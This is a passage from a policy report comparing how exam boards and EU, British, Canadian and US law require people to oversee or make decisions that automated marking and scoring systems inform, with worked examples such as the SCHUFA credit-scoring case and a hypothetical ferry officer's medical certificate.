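The faculty's scores weren't a reliable standard either. Differences between individual raters accounted for 37% of the variation that the statistical model's other factors didn't explain. In *AI-simulated clinical consultations*, an AI examiner agreed with clinicians slightly more than the clinicians agreed with each other (average kappas of 0.39 and 0.33). The candidate in that study was a chatbot, so the result may not apply to human candidates. The AI examiner also struggled when a stricter assessment was needed, which in a licensing exam would mean passing people who should fail.

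Human graders agree much more on simpler tasks. In *Use of Large Language Models for Automated Short-Answer Question Grading*, which covers 902 answers to 12 medical exam questions, the weighted kappas between human graders were 0.90 to 0.92. A model that scored 0.60 would be a poor substitute for those graders, but it might be about as good as another examiner on a task where experienced examiners only reach 0.60 with each other.

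### Where to put the person

In England, usually only one examiner reads an answer, unless the exam board picks it for a quality check or the student asks for a review. So Ofqual's rule normally gives each answer one human reading, and some ways of adding AI would mean answers are checked more than they are now.

The table compares the main designs that Williamson discusses. The hours are invented, and assume 100,000 answers that each take six minutes to mark.

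| Design | Examiners' hours | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| One examiner marks each answer | 10,000 | Most mistakes go unnoticed |
| AI marks first, and an examiner re-marks every answer | 10,000 | The examiner drifts towards the AI's mark |
| An examiner and AI mark separately, and a second examiner settles the 8% where they differ widely | 10,800 | Nobody notices a mistake that both make |
| AI marks most answers, and examiners mark the 10% it is likeliest to get wrong | 1,000 | Students face two different standards |
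| AI marks, and examiners check 5% | 500 | One unexplained error casts doubt on every other mark |
| AI marks, and specialists watch the statistics | Almost none | No examiner reads any student's answer |

Having an examiner re-mark everything after the AI saves no time if the examiner does the job properly, although it seems the most reassuring design. If it does save time, examiners are probably just glancing at the AI's mark and accepting it.

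Separate marking avoids this, because the examiner commits to a mark before seeing the AI's. It costs slightly more than ordinary marking but improves quality. Ofqual already encourages a similar practice, using AI to check human marking. An exam board would still have to monitor whether the flagged answers came disproportionately from one group of students.

Checking a sample of marks saves a lot of work until somebody finds a bad one. If the board can't explain the bad mark, it can't tell how many others are wrong and may have to re-mark all 100,000 answers. If it can explain it, it could re-mark only the affected answers, but those students would then have faced a slightly different standard from everyone else. Watching the statistics takes even less work. Specialists would notice if average marks on one question suddenly dropped, but would be very unlikely to notice that one student's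 original answer got 4 when it deserved 14.

### The American bar examiners' second grader

NCBE, the organisation whose questions California had stopped using, is considering a design close to separate marking. In July 2026, 2,640 people completed the first live sitting of its NextGen bar exam, according to NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026). The states and territories that use the exam grade its written answers. Two people grade each answer independently, and a team leader settles any large disagreement (NCBE, 2026).

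Large disagreements between graders were common in trials. McWilliams (2025), NCBE's chief product officer, reports that 39% of answers in a field test needed a team leader. After better training and clearer rubrics, the share fell to 25% in a prototype exam in October 2024, with 118 graders from 47 jurisdictions. On one component, it fell from 36% to 7%. NCBE also mixed in sample answers with agreed scores to check the graders, who matched those scores 90% of the time on average. When only one person marks each answer, as in England, disagreements like these mostly go undetected.

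Double grading is expensive, so NCBE is considering using it for only some of the questions. It is also researching whether AI could give human graders "secondary support". McWilliams doesn't define this precisely, but one version would replace the second grader with a model. If a quarter of answers still needed a team leader, 1,000 answers would take 1,250 human readings instead of 2,250. The danger is that the first grader and the model could both reward confident, fluent writing and agree on too high a score for a weak answer, which would then never reach the team leader.

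Scheer (2025), writing as NCBE's chair in *AI and the Bar Exam*, said that NCBE had never used AI in live scoring and would give the jurisdictions at least a year's notice before doing so. He also promised that experts would review and control any AI-assisted scoring. That leaves open whether they would read every answer, which Ofqual hasn't settled either.

### How much human marking is enough

Williamson calls the type and degree of human involvement needed for accountability "a key regulatory question" but doesn't answer it. Even the present rule is not entirely clear. Ofqual's policy forbids AI as the *sole* marker, but Williamson writes at one point that using AI as a "sole or primary marker" would break the regulations. If she is right about "primary", an exam board couldn't let AI mark first even if an examiner then re-marked every answer.

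Even the narrower wording rules out designs in which examiners check only a sample of the AI's marks. If they check 5%, AI is the sole marker for the other 95% of answers. The wording also rules out designs in which people only monitor the statistics. Unless Ofqual changes its rule or reads it loosely, boards can't use the designs that save the most time, and can use AI mainly to improve marking that people still do.

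Williamson also cites an argument from the legal scholar Tjong Tjin Tai that AI makes a decision whenever a person approves its output without scrutiny. On that view, nominal review leaves AI as the sole marker, and Ofqual would need a way to detect such review. A board could mix in answers with deliberately wrong AI marks and see how many the examiners correct. That is simpler than defining how many minutes a proper reading takes.

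Examiners also need to stay good at marking. Many are practising teachers, and Williamson worries that if AI did most of the marking, fewer of them would keep the skill. The board would then have fewer people able to tell when the model was wrong, or to take over if it failed during the summer's marking.

Students may expect more of a marking system than experts do. Williamson notes that students currently expect someone who understands their work to mark it, and that a system could satisfy specialists while remaining opaque to the students it grades. Students can also challenge a mark and have it reviewed. Ofqual's definition of an assessor covers reviewing as well as marking, so the interpretation that stops AI from marking alone should also stop it from deciding a challenge alone.

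## European and British law on automated decisions

Ofqual's rule applies only to marking, but Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, covers decisions about people by almost any organisation, including a licensing board. It gives people a right not to have software alone make important decisions about them. Britain kept the article when it left the EU, then replaced it with looser rules in February 2026. The EU's AI Act requires people to oversee certain AI systems but doesn't usually require them to make the decisions.

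### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 of the GDPR, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, applies to a decision about a person that is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects for that person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

Refusing a licence is plainly a decision, and it has a legal effect because working without the licence is illegal. Voluntary certificates are less clear, but someone who loses one can lose their job, which is probably significant enough for Article 22 to apply. The article isn't limited to refusals, so it also covers a licence that software grants on its own.

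The GDPR's phrase "solely on automated processing" applies to any kind of software. NCCA exempts adaptive tests that follow predefined rules, and Ofqual doesn't count a fixed marking rule as AI. The GDPR has no such exemption, so on a literal reading, a computer that fails a candidate for scoring 127 when the pass mark is 130 is making an automated decision, just as a language model is when it fails a candidate based on her essay.

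Three exceptions let an organisation automate a decision: if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A state licensing board can't easily use the contract exception, because a licence isn't a contract. Consent is also doubtful, because an applicant who must agree or give up her career isn't choosing freely. A board that wants to automate its decisions will therefore usually need a law that allows it. A private certification body has a better chance of relying on its contract with the candidate.

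If an organisation relies on contract or consent, the person can at least ask for a human to intervene, give her own view and contest the decision, according to the text in Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. Automated decisions also can't use especially sensitive data, such as health records, without explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. This matters to any board that asks applicants about addiction or mental illness.

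Huq argued that extra process can't help when the relevant facts are already fixed, so these safeguards do little for someone who failed a multiple-choice exam by three marks. They help much more when the person has evidence to present, such as the letter and court record of the nurse with the old drug conviction.

### When a person's involvement is real

In guidelines adopted in 2018, the EU's data protection regulators wrote that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating" human involvement. If an employee routinely applies the software's output without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. For human involvement to count, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

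A Dutch appeal court reached a similar conclusion about Uber in 2023. Uber had cut off drivers it suspected of fraud and said its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that the staff's role had been little more than symbolic.

The reviewer who signed forty refusals without opening a file would fail this test, even though she had full authority to disagree. Owen Pratt's reviewer might also fail it if she read only the score sheet, because the recording of his crane test is surely relevant data.

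The test is harder to apply to a reviewer who opens every file, spends four minutes on it and agrees with the software 99% of the time. She has authority, competence and the data, but whether she has any influence depends on what she would do if the software were wrong. The paperwork can't show this, though experiments can test how reviewers in general respond to software errors.

Article 22 does not apply if a person is genuinely involved in the decision. The applicant then loses the article's right to contest the decision and has to rely on whatever appeal the licensing law provides.

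### The SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 had a gap when one company produced a score and another acted on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with this in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit-scoring company. A SCHUFA score estimates how likely someone is to repay a loan, based on the past behaviour of people with similar characteristics.

A lender relied on a SCHUFA score to refuse credit to a person called OQ in the court papers. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* recounts that OQ then asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score and demanded that it erase some of the data. SCHUFA disclosed the score and explained its method in general terms, but treated the details as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection regulator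 in the state of Hesse declined to pursue the matter, so OQ sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the case to the CJEU.

SCHUFA can plausibly argue that it makes no decision, because a bank is free to lend to someone with a bad score. The bank can say that its decision wasn't solely automated if an employee looked at the application before refusing it. If both are right, Article 22 doesn't protect the applicant. The bank also can't explain the score to the applicant, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it.

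In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU rejected the argument that a credit score cannot itself be a decision, reading the word broadly enough to include it. This was the difficult question in the case. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site about constitutional law, points out that two other elements were never really in dispute, since refusing credit is the kind of decision that Article 22 covers and SCHUFA produces its scores automatically. TLT, a British law firm, explains that on the effect on the borrower, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

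The CJEU held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a person's credit score and a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with that person. In its press release, the court described this as giving the score a "determining role". According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody has objected.

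The ruling didn't make credit scoring illegal. Michalsons reports that the CJEU sent the case back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German law validly authorised it. The CJEU didn't say how often a bank must follow the score before it counts as drawing strongly on it. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how banks use scores and didn't examine the practice itself.

As a result, SCHUFA can no longer send people to the bank for an explanation that the bank doesn't have. In a 2025 case about an Austrian credit company, the Court added that people are entitled to an explanation they can understand of how the company actually used their data, and that a formula alone isn't enough.

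### A fitness score that a licensing board nearly always follows

Suppose a company in an EU country sells licensing boards a fitness score from 0 to 100, based on an applicant's training, job history and past complaints. Clara Weiss, a fictional nurse, applies to one of these boards and scores 34. Last year that board received 200 applications with scores below 40 and refused 194 of them, with an official signing each refusal.

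The CJEU's ruling was about credit agencies and contracts, so a court would have to extend it to cover Clara's case. But its reasoning fits her case well. The company's score is automatic, the refusal has legal effects, and a low score leads to a refusal 97% of the time. If a court agreed, the company itself would be making a decision about Clara, and it would need one of the three exceptions. It has no contract with her, and her consent carries little weight if the board requires the score. Unless a national law authorises such scoring, the company is probably breaking the GDPR.

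The company's legal position would then depend on how the board reviews files, which the company doesn't control. If the board hires more staff and they start reading the files properly, the score may no longer count as a decision.

Officials might have refused the same people without seeing the score, so a figure of 97% doesn't prove that the board draws strongly on it. The board could test this by giving its officials 100 low-scoring files with the score removed. If they refuse only 60, the score accounts for about 37 refusals in every 100, and Clara has a strong case. If they refuse 95, the score hardly matters. Last year's figures are consistent with both situations, and the judgment's phrase "in almost all cases" describes both, which is a weakness of the judgment.

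Computer-marked exams could raise the same issue. If a testing company marks by computer and sends the results to a board that never licenses anyone who fails, its relationship to the board is much like SCHUFA's to a bank. Few people would want to abolish such exams, so the sensible answer is for the licensing law to authorise them and provide for appeals, as Article 22 allows.

High scores may also decide the outcome. If the board licensed 1,790 of the 1,800 applicants who scored 40 or more, those scores would count as decisions too, and a regulator could act without waiting for a complaint. But Article 22 protects the applicant, because the decision is about them, and gives no rights to a patient harmed by an unfit nurse.

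### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package to simplify digital regulation. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would weaken a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal would also have made the contract exception easier to use.

The first draft from the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, removed the change altogether, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council's May 2026 draft restored part of it in the explanatory text (Council of the EU, 2026). Under that text, an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. If several automated methods worked equally well, the organisation should choose the less intrusive one.

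This change would settle when automation counts as necessary for a contract. On a strict reading it almost never does, since people managed contracts before computers. The change would help a private certification body that wants to automate its decisions, but not a state board, which has no contract with its applicants.

Governments agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament can start once Parliament agrees its own position, The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that in June, a draft report from two of the Parliament's committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier draft. The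 existing Article 22 applies until the two sides reach a deal.

### Which exams the AI Act treats as high-risk

The AI Act regulates systems according to the harm they could do. It allows high-risk systems but requires their developers and users to test, document and oversee them. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses in eight areas, including education and employment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to read this list.

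In education, the high-risk uses are deciding admissions, evaluating what students have learned, choosing their level of education, and watching for cheating during tests. In employment, they include recruiting and selecting people, deciding promotions and dismissals, and monitoring workers' performance.

A developer may decide for itself that a system on the list is exempt from the high-risk rules if the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has finished, detects patterns in past decisions or prepares for an assessment. It can't exempt a system that profiles people, which means using their data to evaluate things like their performance or reliability.

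| System in the Commission's draft | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Grades tests that count towards a student's final mark | High-risk | It evaluates learning |
| Averages marks that teachers have given | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Checks a teacher's exam for grammar and ambiguous wording | Exempt | Improves finished work |
| Watches candidates during a college's certification exam | High-risk | It looks for cheating in a test |
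| Tells a proctor whether behaviour she found suspicious looks like cheating | Exempt | Improves finished work |
| Tests the eyesight of applicants for pilots' jobs | High-risk | It evaluates job candidates |

The exemption for the proctor's tool is hard to defend. The Commission says elsewhere that an improvement shouldn't change the position of the person affected, and that a system which evaluates a specific case isn't merely preparatory. A report that a candidate's typing is "consistent with cheating" evaluates that candidate and could lead to an accusation. It is also doubtful that the proctor had finished her work, since she had only a suspicion beforehand.

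A developer can't avoid the rules by adding a person to the process. European Commission officials write that human involvement has no effect on whether a use is on the list, and that requiring it isn't enough for an exemption. Article 22, by contrast, stops applying when a person is genuinely involved. A developer also can't avoid the rules by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts, because the draft treats the parts as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about someone. A licensing tool that made ten "little tiny decisions", like those DCSA's official described, would count as a single system.

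It is less clear whether the list covers a professional licensing exam, and this may depend on who runs the exam. The draft counts an educational use only if it takes place within, or in the context of, an educational or vocational training institution. It defines these institutions broadly, including private colleges and adult education, and mentions awarding qualifications as one purpose of an evaluation. A medical school's final exam is therefore covered, but an exam run by a licensing board that does no teaching may not be. None of the draft's education examples involves a licensing board.

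The employment area seems more likely to cover licensing, because its title includes "access to self-employment" and a dentist can't open a practice without a licence. The draft adds that independent professionals are protected wherever their access to work depends on AI. However, it describes recruitment as a process that leads to a contract, and selection of the self-employed as something their clients do. A board doesn't hire or engage the people it licenses. The list of uses is also exhaustive, so it is risky to read the heading as covering a use that isn't listed.

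An independent board's exam is probably not high-risk under the draft. An airline that tests applicants' eyesight with AI has to meet all the high-risk requirements, but an aviation authority using the same system to issue licences might not. This is odd, because the authority's refusal would do more damage by keeping someone out of every airline. The Commission could remove the doubt by adding a licensing board to its examples.

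The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was that the technical standards weren't ready, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* notes that the postponement didn't change the core requirements.

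### What Article 14 asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves strangely
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
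- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case
- stop the system safely.

A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

This list is more practical than those in most certification rules because it makes the developer partly responsible for whether oversight can work. If a model marks essays and gives only a number, an overseer can't interpret the result well, and that is a problem for the developer as well as the board. The duty on automation bias only requires the system to let people stay aware of the bias, and whether awareness helps them resist it is an empirical question.

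Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't require a person to decide each case. Suppose a university uses a model to mark 5,000 final exams, while two trained lecturers watch the statistics, read 100 of the exams and can change any mark. That may well satisfy Article 14. But no person has considered the other 4,900 exams, so those marks are still automated decisions under the GDPR, and the university needs an exception for them.

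For systems that identify people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd, Article 14 of the AI Act normally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The article has no similar rule for systems used in exams or recruitment.

One provision of the Act treats bad outcomes differently from good ones. A person can demand an explanation of a decision based on the output of most Annex III systems if the decision significantly affects her and she thinks it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. A student who failed could use this right.

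### Britain's looser rule

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in British law with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a shift from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a permissive system with safeguards.

A British licensing board can now let a model refuse an applicant without meeting one of the three exceptions, provided the board has an ordinary legal basis for using her data. It must tell her about the decision, let her comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asks. The old restrictions largely remain for sensitive data, so a board that screens health records still needs a special justification.

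The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, according to the version of the law published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. That would count against a board that nearly always follows a fitness score, even though British courts don't have to follow the SCHUFA judgment, which came after Brexit. Ministers can declare by regulation that a certain kind of involvement is or isn't meaningful.

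For ordinary decisions, the definition covers both approvals and refusals, but the Act's separate rules for the police and other law enforcement bodies cover only decisions with adverse effects.

The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, published *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, its draft guidance on the new rules, for consultation on 31 March 2026. According to Inside Privacy, a reviewer should have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Keystone Law adds that the reviewer must be able to change the outcome before it takes effect. Human review only on appeal therefore doesn't make the original decision any less automated. The final guidance was due later in 2026, with a statutory code of practice to follow, according to Edwin Coe.

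The ICO also says that designing or building a system doesn't count as meaningful involvement, because it happens before any real decision and so can't directly influence a particular outcome. This contradicts the argument used to defend the American nursing exam, that people decide a case in advance by writing a rule whose results they can predict. The ICO's reason is rather weak for such a rule, since the people who set a cut score influence results more directly than many reviewers do.

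The ICO's position is easier to defend in practice, because the definition would exclude nothing if designing a rule counted as human involvement. Treating a fixed rule as automated also restricts the board less in Britain than in the EU, because the board may still go ahead if it offers the safeguards.

### The argument over the British change

The British government wanted a "more permissive framework", as quoted in Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making*. The usual argument for such a framework is efficiency. Sim writes in *ICO Calls for Safeguards in Automated Hiring Decisions* that good automated systems can help employers handle many applications quickly and consistently, and they can do the same for a board with a backlog. A permissive law may also make organisations more honest. Under Article 22, a board that can't find an exception has a strong incentive to hire someone to sign refusals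 and call that human involvement. A British board has less reason to pretend, because it can admit that the decision was automated.

The main argument against the change is that its safeguards rely on the applicant to realise that the decision may be wrong, know that she can ask for a person, and then ask for one. The EU's rule protects her by default, at least in principle.

An example shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose a model refuses 400 applicants and 40 of these refusals are wrong. A careful reviewer would correct 80% of the wrong ones, while a nominal reviewer would correct 10%. (This leaves aside rightful refusals that a reviewer might overturn by mistake.)

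| Arrangement | Wrong refusals corrected, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| A careful person reviews every refusal | 32 |
| A careful person reviews on request, and a quarter of wrongly refused people ask | 8 |
| A nominal reviewer signs every refusal | 4 |

The European rule is far better if boards follow it properly, but applicants do better under the British one if boards mostly just sign off on decisions. The British result depends heavily on the share of applicants who ask for a review. If three-quarters did, a careful reviewer would correct 24 mistakes.

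The evidence so far is discouraging. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Keystone Law quotes a finding that employers will need more safeguards than they seem to have. Edwin Coe says that many organisations use AI hiring tools without realising that the law on automated decisions applies to them. An employer that doesn't know it is making automated decisions won't tell applicants that they can ask for human intervention, so few applicants will ask for it.

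## Canadian and US federal rules on when a person must decide

Article 22 of the GDPR has a single threshold, which is whether an automated decision significantly affects someone. Canada's federal government uses four levels. A department scores each automated system with a questionnaire, and a person must make the final decision if the score falls in the top two levels.

Canada's federal rule is in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019. The directive doesn't bind the provincial bodies that license most Canadian professionals, but federal departments also certify people, including pilots and ship's officers.

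According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies to about 97 institutions, though not to the tax agency. It applies even when an officer makes the decision, if software recommends a result, scores the applicant or merely summarises her file for the officer.

Canada's directive doesn't apply to software that only does calculations or follows a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18, so it probably exempts a computer that compares an exam score with a pass mark fixed by regulation. This is sensible, because otherwise a rule based on stakes would require a person to confirm the arithmetic on every important exam. The directive does apply to software that follows rules officials developed using their own judgement. The American software that approves clean clearance files follows rules of this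 kind, but a Canadian equivalent would be exempt as a national security system.

### How the questionnaire sets the level

The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* gives the maximum score for each area.

| Area | Maximum points | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 13% |
| System | 17 | 10% |
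| Algorithm | 15 | 9% |
| Type of decision | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 55 | 33% |

The system's percentage score then determines its level.

| Level | Score | Typical effects of the decision | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, reversible and brief | Software or a person |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, likely reversible and short-term | Software or a person |
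| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse and ongoing | A person |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible and permanent | A person |

For the top two levels, the directive's 2023 text requires that "the final decision must be made by a human." It also requires human involvement at specific points earlier in the process. The government amended the directive in June 2025, and Mabkhout (2026), in *Directive*, confirms that the amended version still requires a human final decision only at Levels III and IV. This requirement covers both approvals and refusals, unlike NCCA's rule on adverse decisions.

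Under this scoring, whether a person must decide depends less on the stakes than it seems to. A system with the maximum score for impact and type of decision but zero for everything else would have 60 points, or 36%, and be in Level II. No real system would score zero on everything else, but even the gravest possible effects aren't enough by themselves to require a person to decide. The data questions are also worth slightly more than the impact questions.

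Another 41 questions, worth 77 points, ask what the department has done to reduce the risks, such as consulting experts or keeping an audit trail. A department that gets at least 80% of these points can take 15% off its risk score. Suppose two departments each have a system with 98 risk points, or 58%. One gets 61 points for its precautions and stays in Level III. The other gets 62, so its risk score falls to 83.3, or 49%, and it drops to Level II, where a person no longer has to make the decision. Consulting a university may well make a system safer, but it is a poor substitute for having a person read the applicant's file.

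### What the 2025 amendment changed

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Progress on AI in government* describes the amendment as making systems more transparent, senior officials more accountable, and testing and monitoring stronger. Mabkhout adds that departments must now formally approve their assessments before publishing them, and must test for possible violations of people's rights and freedoms. Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026).

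The consultation draft, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), was more specific about the person's role. At Levels III and IV, people would have to review the software's recommendations "for accuracy and appropriateness" and be able to override them. Departments would also have to record overrides and use the records to find problems.

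A log of overrides could help expose reviews done in name only. The reviewer who signed forty unread refusals would have left an empty log, and a manager could have asked why. Mabkhout criticises the amended directive for not addressing automation bias, which a duty to make the final decision does not prevent.

### A ferry officer's medical certificate

Suppose Canada's transport department buys a tool that recommends whether to renew the medical certificates of ships' officers. The tool reads a doctor's report, test results and a list of medicines, and an official decides. Joan Mercer, a hypothetical ferry officer with diabetes, applies to renew her certificate.

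The questions below are shortened from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025). These answers would probably raise the score.

| Question | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| What does the decision concern? | Licensing and health |
| Does the system make assessments that need judgement? | Yes, it weighs medical evidence |
| Is the algorithm hard to explain? | Yes, if it is a large learned model |
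| How long could the effects last? | Years, if Joan loses her career |
| How much could the decision affect people's economic interests? | High impact |
| How much could it affect people's health? | Very high impact, if passengers count |
| How serious is it if the system wrongly includes or overlooks someone? | Very high impact |
| Does it use personal information? | Yes |
| Does it analyse unstructured data, such as written notes? | Yes |

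The health question is the most open to interpretation. It covers effects on "individuals", and officials who think only of Joan may decide that a certificate can't do her much harm. They would answer very differently if they considered the 400 passengers on her ferry. The reversibility question has the same problem, because Joan can overturn a wrongful refusal with a new medical report, but if she is wrongly certified and passengers drown, the harm is permanent.

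Officials who don't know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. A department that never asks its vendor how the model works could therefore get a lower risk score than one that asks and learns that nobody can explain it.

If the tool is rated Level III anyway, an official must make the final decision on every application, including easy renewals. Under the 2023 text, the department's top official must also approve the system before it goes into use. At least one qualified expert must review it, and the department must publish the findings. Staff must complete training, and Joan must get a plain-language explanation if the department refuses her.

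If a good score for precautions lowers the tool to Level II, the department still needs the expert review, but the directive would let the software renew or refuse certificates without an official.

### Software that can approve part of a visa application

Canada's immigration department rated its software for sorting overseas visitor visa applications as Level II. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the published assessment with what applicants wrote on Reddit.

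The software sorts applications by complexity and can decide by itself that an applicant is eligible, but not that an applicant is ineligible. An officer separately checks whether the applicant is admissible and can reopen eligibility if something looks wrong. Officers make the final decision on every application, and only they can refuse one. Level II doesn't require the department to leave any of these decisions to people.

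Officers don't see the sorting rules or the software's analysis, and this should help them form their own view. But an officer who receives a file with eligibility still undecided can probably guess that the software didn't approve it.

The model is a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple questions. The National Research Council, a federal research agency, reviewed it and suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept the tree because it was easier to explain. That helps officials and auditors more than applicants, who don't see the tree.

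The department rated the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the software only makes positive determinations. However, the 2025 questionnaire covers the effects of the *decision*, not the software's contribution to it. On that reading, the software's inability to refuse anyone shouldn't lower the rating, because an applicant refused by an officer loses just as much.

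Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums, and about 5% of them fell into topics specific to visitor visas. One pregnant woman wanted her parents with her when her baby was born, but an earlier application for them had failed. Another person reported that the official processing time had risen from about 210 days to over 390. The posts show how much a visitor visa can matter and that a long wait can cause some of the same harm as a refusal, but they aren't a representative sample and don't show how the software handled anyone's file.

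Since 2018, officers have also used Chinook, an Excel-based tool that condenses applications to speed up their review. Immigration lawyers complained that refusals had become generic and seemed unconnected to the evidence. The department replied that Chinook isn't AI and doesn't make decisions. The directive would cover a new tool that summarised files this way, but it exempts systems from before April 2020 unless a department has changed them significantly.

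In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a man who had been refused a work permit argued that Chinook had made the decision. The Federal Court found that an officer had made it, and held that the question was whether the decision was reasonable, regardless of whether AI had played a part. Under this approach, an applicant can challenge bad reasons, but showing that the officer relied on a summary probably won't help much.

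### The American memorandum on high-impact AI

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the President, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. Under its single threshold, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to jobs and government services, or health and safety. OMB also lists uses that it presumes to be high-impact, much as the EU lists high-risk ones, but an agency can conclude in writing that a particular use doesn't meet the definition. As in Canada, involving a person doesn't exempt the system.

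Crossing the American threshold doesn't require a person to decide. The agency must test the AI before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who operate it and provide suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, people harmed by a decision should have access to a timely human review and an appeal, which helps only refused applicants. OMB's 2024 memorandum also told agencies to let people opt out of AI in favour of a human where practicable, but the 2025 version dropped this.

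An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements for a particular system. The officer must determine in writing that meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency has to report the waiver to OMB but doesn't need its permission. A Canadian department that wants an exception must apply to a government-wide review board.

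Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt the required practices. OMB can replace a memorandum without Congress, and the 2024 one lasted only about a year. The Canadian government can also rewrite its directive, but it has kept the rule on human final decisions through every amendment since 2019.

### A fixed score or the agency's judgement

The US Coast Guard issues medical certificates to American mariners. If it used a tool like the one in Joan's case, it would first have to decide whether the tool's recommendation was a "principal basis" for the result. It could argue that the doctor's report was the real basis and that the tool only organised that report. Even if the tool counted as high-impact, the Coast Guard could use it to refuse a mariner automatically, as long as the agency judged the oversight suitable and the mariner could appeal to a person. It could also use the tool to renew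 certificates automatically. In Canada, a Level III score would require a person to make both kinds of decision.

The American approach lets an agency match its oversight to the case. The Coast Guard could have a doctor decide every application from someone with diabetes while software renews certificates for healthy 25-year-olds. Canada gives the whole system one score, so the same rule covers simple renewals and unusual cases. A person must decide all of them at Level III and need not decide any at Level II. But the American flexibility also means that two agencies with identical tools can reach opposite conclusions, and an applicant can't tell from the memorandum whether a person will decide her case.

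Canada's approach is easier for outsiders to check because they can read a published assessment and dispute a particular answer. But departments score their own systems, and a department that wants to save staff time has a reason to prefer a score of 50% to one of 51%. Das and colleagues found that only nine of the 65 risk questions asked for a long explanation, and that many of the supporting documents weren't public.

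Some systems may have no published assessment. Mabkhout counts 32 published assessments on the government's website, compared with more than 400 AI systems in its public register. Many of those systems are still in development or fall outside the directive, so the gap doesn't prove that departments are breaking the rule. If a department does break it, the directive gives the applicant no remedy.

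Canada could tie its threshold more closely to the stakes by requiring a person to decide, whatever the total score, if any answer shows that a wrong approval could kill someone or a wrong refusal could end a career. A good audit trail could then no longer offset a risk to ferry passengers, for example.

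## Experiments on whether human reviewers correct the machine

When Canada requires an official to make the final decision on a ferry officer's medical certificate, it assumes that the official will notice when the software is wrong. Researchers have tested this kind of assumption many times, mostly in medicine, criminal justice and hiring. The results are discouraging overall, but they vary a good deal.

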